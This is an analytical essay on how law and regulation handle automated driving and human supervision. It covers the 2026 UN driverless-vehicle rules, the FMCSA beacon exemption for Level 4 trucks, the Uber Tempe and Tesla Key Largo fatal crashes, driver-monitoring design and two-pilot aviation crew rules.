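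Some governments wanted a new convention on automated driving rather than another change to the existing ones, and in 2021 a UN group of experts began drafting a legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. Such a treaty could turn recommendations that the Global Forum adopted in 2018 into binding duties, such as a system's duty to obey traffic rules. But Smith notes that for governments that think an old convention forbids driverless cars, a new treaty could remove that obligation only if all the parties to the old one joined it.

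### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two sets because countries check vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals, most of which have an authority examine each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes afterwards.

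The main requirements fall on the manufacturer:

- A safety management system is the company's own set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards, from design until the last vehicle leaves the road. An auditor checks it.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk where it is meant to drive. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
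- In-service monitoring means that the manufacturer tracks how its vehicles perform after sale and reports what it finds.
- Data recording preserves safety-relevant information, so that investigators can reconstruct what the system did.

The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A fixed test works well for a brake, which has to stop a given weight within a given distance. But driving involves too many situations to test them all, and a manufacturer that knew which ones would be tested could tune its software to pass.

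Suppose an automated driving system brakes late for cyclists at dusk. In an ordinary car, the driver is supposed to see the cyclist and brake. Under the new rules, the manufacturer should have found the weakness in testing, and the approval authority should have asked what evidence covered poor light. If both missed it, reports from vehicles in use should reveal it, and the manufacturer can then correct every car at once. But no driver is there to brake for the first cyclist, so the arrangement depends on earlier checks having caught most serious faults.

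Unlike someone behind the wheel, the people making those checks can take weeks over a question, call in specialists and refuse approval, and they don't have to stay alert through thousands of uneventful miles. Their main weakness is probably that they depend on the manufacturer for information. The manufacturer designs the system, runs most of the tests, writes the safety case and collects the reports from the road. An authority that can't test the manufacturer's claims independently may end up approving documents without proper scrutiny, much as a tired supervisor approves a machine's decisions.

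A single authority may also be checking on behalf of many countries. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those receiving an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Relying on one authority avoids repeating the work in dozens of countries, but if that authority is lenient or short of experts, the others may not find out until the vehicles are on their roads.

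The human benchmark is also ambiguous. A system might crash less often overall than a careful driver but fail in a situation that any careful driver would handle, such as a police officer waving traffic around an accident. Whether it meets the benchmark depends on whether an authority looks at the average or at each kind of situation. In March 2026, the drafters were still working on a separate guidance and interpretation document, and China planned to add more detailed provisions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but described them as a beginning and not as the "definitive validation of this technology".

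Older vehicle rules also assumed a driver, even in provisions that have little to do with driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the amendments keep those regulations applicable to automated vehicles, including ones without traditional driver controls.

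The new regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation becomes binding at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after its adoption. Even once it is in force, a country can decline to apply it. The Global Technical Regulation goes through national rule-making instead, and the United States said in January that it would publish the draft for public comment.

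Smith suggested in 2020 that driverless vehicles "will be driven by their companies", because the firms would keep supervising them, updating the software and maintaining the data. The UN rules come close to that idea in practice by giving the manufacturer duties that end only when its vehicles leave the road, although they don't call it the driver.

### Warning triangles for a truck with no driver

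Even where a company has taken over the driving, other rules may still require someone on board. When a commercial truck in the United States stops on a road or its shoulder for anything but a normal traffic stop, federal rules require "the driver" to switch on the hazard flashers and set out warning devices as soon as possible, and within ten minutes. These are usually three reflective triangles, placed at set distances in front of and behind the truck. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must place them where approaching traffic will see them in time.

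A driverless truck can turn on its flashers but can't place a warning triangle down the road. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, therefore applied for an exemption from the triangle requirement. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck safety regulator, put their application out for comment in March 2023. They proposed flashing amber beacons high on the cab for trucks with Level 4 automation, which drive themselves within set conditions and need no human to take over. They wanted the exemption to cover the whole industry. Of the 51 public comments, 25 were broadly in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral.

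The agency refused the exemption. US law allows one only if it would probably be at least as safe as the ordinary rule, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) found that the companies' two studies did not show this. Waymo's study put 48 drivers on a test track in Virginia. Aurora's recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck parked beside a Texas interstate, but the beacons were on for only about 64 minutes across eight combinations of road shape and daylight. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether motorists were responding to the beacons or to the truck.

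The results were also mixed. In Aurora's study, slightly more motorists responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but slightly fewer did so in five of the eight settings. At the bend on Waymo's track, 9 of 12 daytime drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with 12 of 12 for the truck with triangles. FMCSA called the beacons' performance there significantly worse, but the groups were too small to support that. If the two devices were equally good, all three misses would fall on the beacon side by chance about one time in nine. But the applicants had to show that beacons were probably as safe, and this result doesn't show that because it could easily hide a real difference.

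The agency also had a physical reason to worry about bends. A beacon is fixed to the cab, while a driver can put a triangle well behind the truck. Suppose the cab is 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear doors and a triangle stands 100 feet behind them. The beacon is then 160 feet further from approaching traffic than the triangle, a distance that a car at 65 miles per hour covers in about 1.7 seconds. On a straight road, a bright light at a good height can more than make up for this, but around a blind corner, approaching drivers may not see the beacon until they see the truck.

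The applicants answered that beacons come on at once, while triangles may take ten minutes to appear. That is an advantage because a stopped truck is a hazard during those minutes. But in both studies people switched on the beacons, so the agency had no evidence of when a self-driving truck would turn them on.

### From refusal to exemption

Aurora sued over the refusal. In October 2025 the government granted it a temporary waiver, and Aurora said it would drop the case, as Truck Drivers US reported. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could also use the waiver, and Kodiak Robotics joined it. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's next application, describes the waiver's first three months. Thirty-four trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, with their beacons on for a total of nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no faults, and no collisions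 while its trucks were stopped with the beacons on. It submitted this record with the same two studies from 2022.

The record is good evidence that the equipment works but weak evidence about crashes. If other vehicles hit stopped trucks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no crash in *T* hours is *e* to the power −λ*T*, which stays above 5% as long as λ*T* is below about 3. The record covers about 10 hours, so it is compatible with any rate up to about 0.3 crashes an hour, or one every 3.3 hours at the roadside. Triangles surely do far better than that, so ten hours without a crash cannot show that beacons are as good.

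The agency nevertheless granted a five-year exemption, from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) summarises its conditions, several of which correspond to faults the agency found in the earlier request.

| Objection in 2024 | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The applicants wanted to allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness" | Designated mounting points and minimum brightness |
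| No evidence on how the beacons would survive an electrical failure | Redundant power sources |
| No evidence on when a self-driving truck would switch them on | As soon as possible, and within five minutes |
| Unknown companies could use the exemption | Each company must notify the agency in writing and show that it complies |
| The agency could not easily monitor the results | Annual reports, and notice of relevant crashes within five days |
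| Evidence from two places for a nationwide exemption | Each truck must stay within its validated operating area |

Trucks using the exemption also may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected that the evidence did not cover the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks encounter. Other groups said bends, hills and trailers might hide the lights. The agency concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new controls, met the legal standard.

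The association's members compete with driverless trucks for work, but its objection is still sound. The new conditions address vaguely specified equipment and poor monitoring better than they address bends and hills, where approaching drivers may not see even a brighter light with two power supplies in time. Safety therefore depends largely on how carefully each company validates its operating area, and on whether the crash reports lead the agency to act before the fleet grows from about a hundred trucks to the thousands Aurora expects.

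### Human hands and human judgement

The triangle rule names the driver mainly because someone had to put the triangles out by hand. A regulator could rewrite most of it without mentioning a person, by requiring a stopped truck to give approaching traffic a clear warning within a set time. If a machine can meet that requirement, the original rule needed a person for manual work, which the machine can do under an exemption with good equipment standards. This may also improve safety, since the driver no longer has to walk beside fast traffic in the dark. Aurora has suggested extending the beacons to trucks with human drivers for that reason.

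The treaty clause on control is harder to replace in this way. A regulator can change "a driver able to control the vehicle" to "a vehicle that responds safely to whatever happens", but no brightness test or mounting diagram could show that a vehicle complied. The driver was there to decide what to do, including in situations no one had foreseen. Rules of this kind rely on human judgement, and replacing it takes something like a full system of safety cases, approval and monitoring.

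Many rules require both physical work and judgment. A driver who stops just beyond a bend has to decide where a triangle will do most good, and a beacon fixed to the truck removes both that decision and the walk. A driver who gets out may also notice smoke, leaking fuel or an injured motorist, although the triangle rule doesn't require that. One transit workers' union objected to the original application partly because nobody had tested the beacons on a truck that was on fire or lying on its side. The ban on hazardous cargo reduces the harm from such cases, but another system or a person watching remotely would have to notice them.

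Confusing the two kinds of rule can lead to mistakes in either direction. Keeping a driver in every truck just to set out three warning triangles would be expensive. It is also a mistake to assume that a person in the seat will exercise judgement in time just because they are there to act. The people in the driver's seats did not do so in the fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars.

### Vehicles without pedals

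US vehicle standards also assume a driver with hands and feet, since they specify manual controls. In June 2026 the US transport department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360 reported in *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In October the department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed further equipment rules for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. These would remove manual controls that such vehicles don't need and allow cyan lights to show that a vehicle is driving itself. Federal rules for driverless trucks are also still to come under the department's September 2026 strategy, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*.

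Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, objects that the October changes suit one manufacturer, describing Tesla as the only company with a car that has no steering wheel. Amazon's Zoox also builds a robotaxi without one, so Tesla is not the only company that benefits. A rule can also favour a company and still be sensible. Who benefits matters less than what a pedal does for safety in a vehicle that nobody on board is supposed to drive.

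A brake pedal works the brakes and also lets somebody on board overrule the automated system. Its braking function is easy to replace, because a regulator can require the vehicle to stop within the same distance on an electronic command. The ability to overrule the system is worth little if the passenger is asleep or has never learned to drive, and a frightened passenger who braked hard on a motorway could cause a crash. But without a pedal, a passenger who sees the car heading into danger can do nothing unless the designers provide another way to stop it, such as an emergency button. Police and tow-truck crews may also need a way to move a stranded vehicle.

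The cyan lights would signal to people outside the car that they shouldn't count on a driver seeing or responding to them. Pedestrians often look for the driver's eyes before stepping into the road, and officers directing traffic expect someone behind the windscreen to respond to a wave. Under the October proposal, a car with driver assistance would keep its wheel and pedals, and the person using them would still be its driver.

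## Two fatal crashes with a supervising driver

Two American crashes show that supervision can fail even when the driver has working controls and enough time to use them. In March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Neither driver was watching the road. Arizona convicted the Uber driver and did not prosecute the company, while a Florida jury found Tesla one-third at fault.

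### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system for routes the company had mapped in advance. Because the system was still under development, an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

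| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classes her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclasses her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclasses her as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
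| 1.5 | Reclasses her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle fully in its path; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

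The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The label changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since it trained its operators on a closed course to watch for them.

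Uber had also restricted what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking very abruptly, the system waited one second before responding. The delay gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system slowed the car only gradually, even though braking hard might have made the impact less severe.

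A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its own limits allowed, the car would have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low 30s instead of 39 mph. With the quicker build-up of braking that Uber permitted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber engineers solved both problems after the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

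The operator could have prevented the crash. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead and would have been in an attentive driver's normal field of view. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Because a driver might have spotted her earlier, the NTSB estimated that the operator had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much farther than was visible in the video.

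### Who was watching the operator

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On her previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input then.

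The NTSB, citing research by Parasuraman and his colleagues, called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. But complacency may not explain everything, because streaming a programme was a choice rather than a lapse of attention, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone at the wheel. A long run of uneventful trips probably made breaking the rule seem safe.

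Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It usually checked on operators after someone reported a violation, and nobody had reported her. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The 18 cases were a warning that the problem went beyond one employee, and routine viewing of the recordings could have revealed her behaviour well before the crash.

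Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet made note-taking easier and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the driver and eliminated a safeguard, since a passenger might have seen Herzberg or reminded the driver to do her job.

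That is plausible, but pairs in Skitka's flight experiment missed as many events as people working alone. The reminder may therefore have mattered more than the second observer, because it is harder for a driver to stream a show with a colleague in the next seat. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

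### One conviction

In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury later indicted the operator for negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but the operator had more control than that term implies. She had a clear view, working brakes and at least two seconds to act. The NTSB also named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

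Only the operator faced charges, perhaps partly because the law gave no other party a definite duty. Arizona prohibits drivers from watching video, but it had no safety-focused process for approving a company's tests. At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports voluntarily and did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held testing permits in California. A prosecutor could easily identify the rule the operator broke, but no rule specified how often Uber had to review its recordings or how many people it had to put in a car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona approve a company's tests only if the company had a plan for managing inattentive operators, which would add a check before anyone took the driver's seat.

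### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The Florida driver, George McGee, was a private owner who had bought a Tesla Model S partly to help with his 100-mile drive home from work. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the crash on 25 April 2019 and identifies which facts both sides accepted.

Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the display warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It struck the Tahoe, which hit Benavides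 Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo survived with serious injuries.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, that is about 11 seconds, several times as long as the Tempe operator had. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, but the alert was little use because McGee wasn't looking at the screen.

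### Who was in control

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole legal cause of the crash. McGee remained the driver while Autopilot was on, and he agreed that he had known this. He had to enable its steering feature while parked, and each time he engaged it he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He had also overridden the cruise control. Distracted drivers crash ordinary cars too, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot. In a statement to NPR, carried by WYSU (2025), Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology".

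Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, provided each is a substantial one, so the plaintiffs did not need to show that McGee was blameless. They argued that his inattention was a predictable result of how Tesla had designed and promoted the system. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers switch the feature on elsewhere, including the two-lane road McGee was on. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In a commercial, Tesla had shown a car apparently driving itself and said that the person in the seat was "only there for legal reasons".

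That line is an unusually blunt description of a human who is only nominally in control, but its role in this crash is doubtful because there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial. McGee said that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not influenced his purchase. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the court criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's words out of context. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that no specific study showed Autopilot users reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

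Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the main design claims go to trial. At that stage she had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs, so her ruling didn't establish that Autopilot was defective. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. It set the victims' compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. McGee had already settled with the victims. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

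Tesla's case for holding the driver responsible is also practical. Some drivers might take less care if they could blame the manufacturer, and under a clear rule everyone knows whose job it is to watch. The two crashes cannot refute this, because drivers who stayed alert for fear of liability do not appear in crash reports. But the Uber operator and McGee both understood the formal rule and still took their eyes off the road. The verdict also left most of the fault with the driver, and dividing liability gives the company a reason to improve its safeguards while the driver still has a reason to brake.

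### How a car checks its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to catch inattention before it leads to a crash. McGee's Tesla measured torque, the slight turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it gave visual and then audible warnings. If the driver ignored enough of them, a "strikeout" switched off the steering feature for the rest of the drive.

Torque on the steering wheel is a rough measure of whether a hand is on it, which is itself a rough measure of whether the driver is watching the road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes owners exchanging tips on fooling the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes, like the one Uber installed after the Tempe crash, comes closer to measuring attention and would detect someone looking at the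 floor, but it can't show whether a driver who is facing the road has taken in what is there.

Tesla's monitor was crude, but it had repeatedly detected McGee's inattention. He received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he often cleared them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On his last drive he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Like Uber, it let a driver continue despite evidence that the driver was not supervising the car.

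Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, argued that a one-week suspension after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that nobody could know when earlier suspensions would have started and ended, or whether McGee would have changed his habits. It also objected that Moore's evidence on how suspensions affect drivers came from informal conversations with Tesla owners. Both objections fairly challenge his confidence about this crash. The general case for a longer suspension is stronger, because drivers have little reason to pay attention if they can cancel the penalty in a few seconds at the roadside.

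Federal agencies reached similar conclusions about the monitoring. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The agency said the system checked the driver too weakly for how much of the driving it did. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

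Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in December 2023 but still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA noted 20 crashes after the recall and opened another investigation into whether it had been adequate. It is impossible to tell from that number whether the changes reduced the risk without knowing how far the recalled cars had travelled.

A newer investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, which is also driver assistance despite its name. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed Johna Story, who was directing traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway in blinding sun. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla recently settled her daughter's lawsuit and that NHTSA stepped up its investigation this year. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did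 not detect until immediately before impact that its cameras could not see properly. In further crashes, it either missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. Tesla has changed the cameras on some older cars in response.

Watching the driver more closely would only partly solve that problem. An attentive driver may see glare or fog before the car detects it and take over without an alert. But the same sun can blind both the driver and the cameras, and a driver may not realise that the cameras are impaired while the car holds its lane as smoothly as usual. Driver-assistance systems therefore have to monitor their own condition as well as the driver's.

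### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending there in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla.

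Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief filed on 9 July by the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who mainly argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. They want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to strike out the punitive damages or limit them to three times the net compensation. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $128 million. Three times the victims' full compensation would be about $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand. The amount Tesla pays could therefore depend on whether the calculation includes the harm the jury attributed to McGee.

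Business groups object to the finding of liability as well as the size of the award. NetChoice, a technology trade association that joined the Chamber's brief, says that the award applies later industry standards to a 2019 car. But the plaintiffs' experts testified at trial that in 2019 Cadillac's Super Cruise already prevented drivers from using it outside the roads it was designed for, which is good evidence that the restriction was feasible. It is harder to say whether one manufacturer's choice makes every other design unreasonably dangerous, and Tesla points out that industry guidance at the time left drivers to decide when to use such features.

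Florida's legislature could also change the rules for future cases. A bill to limit the liability of manufacturers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. Punitive damages are already hard to win in Florida. In another case over a fatal 2019 Tesla crash, a state appeals court barred them because the driver's widow had not shown that the company probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

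### When the driver's override causes the harm

The person in the driver's seat failed to brake in Tempe and Key Largo, but in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, a driver intervened with fatal results. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in his Tesla Model 3 and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight on where the street ended at a junction and hit a house at more than 70 mph, over twice the 30 mph speed limit, killing someone inside.

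Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. It was, but the recorded data show that his foot was controlling the speed. He also said that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Notebookcheck's *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings* notes that he faces a manslaughter charge. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The pedal data do not show whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately, mistook it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it.

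An override puts a person's mistakes into effect as well as their good judgement, though rules on human control, such as the 2016 amendment to the Vienna convention, usually treat the ability to override a machine as a safeguard. The accelerator played a part in Key Largo too. By pressing it, McGee took over the speed and stopped the cruise control from braking, but the car kept steering and he was not watching for obstacles.

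One remedy would be to treat the two pedals differently. Braking usually makes a crash less severe, so the car should almost always allow it. A sensible driver seldom wants to accelerate fully towards a house, so the car could block that, limit its speed or sound a loud warning first. Blocking it every time would also be dangerous, because a driver may need to accelerate hard to clear a railway crossing and the car's sensors may report an obstacle that isn't there. Designers would have to decide in advance what level of confidence the system needs before it overrides the driver.

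## The pilot in command and the second pilot

A driver who overrides a Tesla usually has nobody in the next seat whose job is to object, but on an airliner a second pilot has that job. This arrangement comes from one kind of rule that puts a single pilot in command and a separate kind that sets how many pilots the aircraft must carry.

### Command and crew size

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out the international command rule in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention. The pilot in command must ensure that the flight follows the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot also has final authority over the aircraft and may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The US regulation on command, 14 CFR 91.3, similarly lets the pilot break the general flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that needs immediate action. The pilot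 must then explain in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

Neither text requires the commander to stay in the cockpit for the whole flight. A captain may sleep in a bunk during a long flight and still be pilot in command. The command rule determines who makes the decisions and who is responsible for the flight, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is watching the instruments.

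US minimum-crew rules require airlines to use at least two pilots and to name one of them as pilot in command. In the EU, two pilots must be on duty at the controls on every commercial flight by a turbojet, or by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*.

A separate rule on aircraft design requires a manufacturer to show that the minimum crew can handle the workload, and EASA has certified several small jets, including the HondaJet, for one pilot. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) explains the stricter operating rule for large aircraft partly by the number of people a crash would kill. Repealing that rule would not by itself let one pilot fly a large Airbus, because the manufacturer would still have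 to show that one person could do all the work in every phase of flight.

US law also requires scheduled airlines to use a dispatcher on the ground. The dispatcher plans the flight and shares "joint responsibility" with the pilot in command, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The pilot has final authority in the air, but the dispatcher provides a check and has more time to study the weather.

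### Flying and monitoring

One pilot, called the pilot flying, steers the aircraft or sets the autopilot. The other, called the pilot monitoring, usually handles the radio, reads out checklists, and watches the instruments and the pilot flying. The captain and the first officer normally swap roles from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command in either role.

The pilot monitoring's job differs from sitting alone in front of a machine that seldom fails. The pilot monitoring has tasks to do, and many of the checks come at fixed points. If the procedure calls for an announcement 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its new altitude, the other pilot will notice if it doesn't come. The pilot monitoring can also ask a colleague what they are trying to do, which is often hard to find out from an autopilot. And because the pilots swap roles, each still gets some practice at flying.

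Monitoring is still difficult. Checklists and radio calls draw attention away from the instruments, and pilots, too, become complacent when equipment is reliable. Adding a second person did not help the students in Skitka's study, though they lacked an airline crew's training and division of work.

### How crews miss things

In a 1994 review of 37 major accidents involving US airline crews, the NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error in 31 of them. A high share is expected in a study of accidents, because when one pilot catches the other's mistake, there is usually no accident to investigate. The review therefore shows how the second pilot's check fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

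The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying about equally. First officers may have hesitated to correct a captain. But captains may also have taken the controls more often on difficult flights, so rank is probably only part of the explanation.

Having more pilots in the cockpit doesn't guarantee better monitoring. Three pilots were on the flight deck when Asiana Flight 214 approached San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot flying had unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, more than 30 below its target, and hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three people. The NTSB named inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes and the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor.

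For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This qualifies Bainbridge's worry that operators will lose their manual skills, since those skills seem to decline less than the thinking does.

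Casner and Jonathan Schooler then examined monitoring itself in *Vigilance Impossible* (2015). Unlike people in Mackworth's experiments, the airline pilots they observed did not get steadily worse over a long watch. They missed things when another task interrupted them. When nothing did, their minds wandered, often when it would do little harm but sometimes when it did. An airline can reduce interruptions by moving paperwork to quieter parts of the flight, but that gives pilots more empty time in which to daydream.

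### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how little time a crew may have when automation hands over control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes before the handover, as the rules allowed, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

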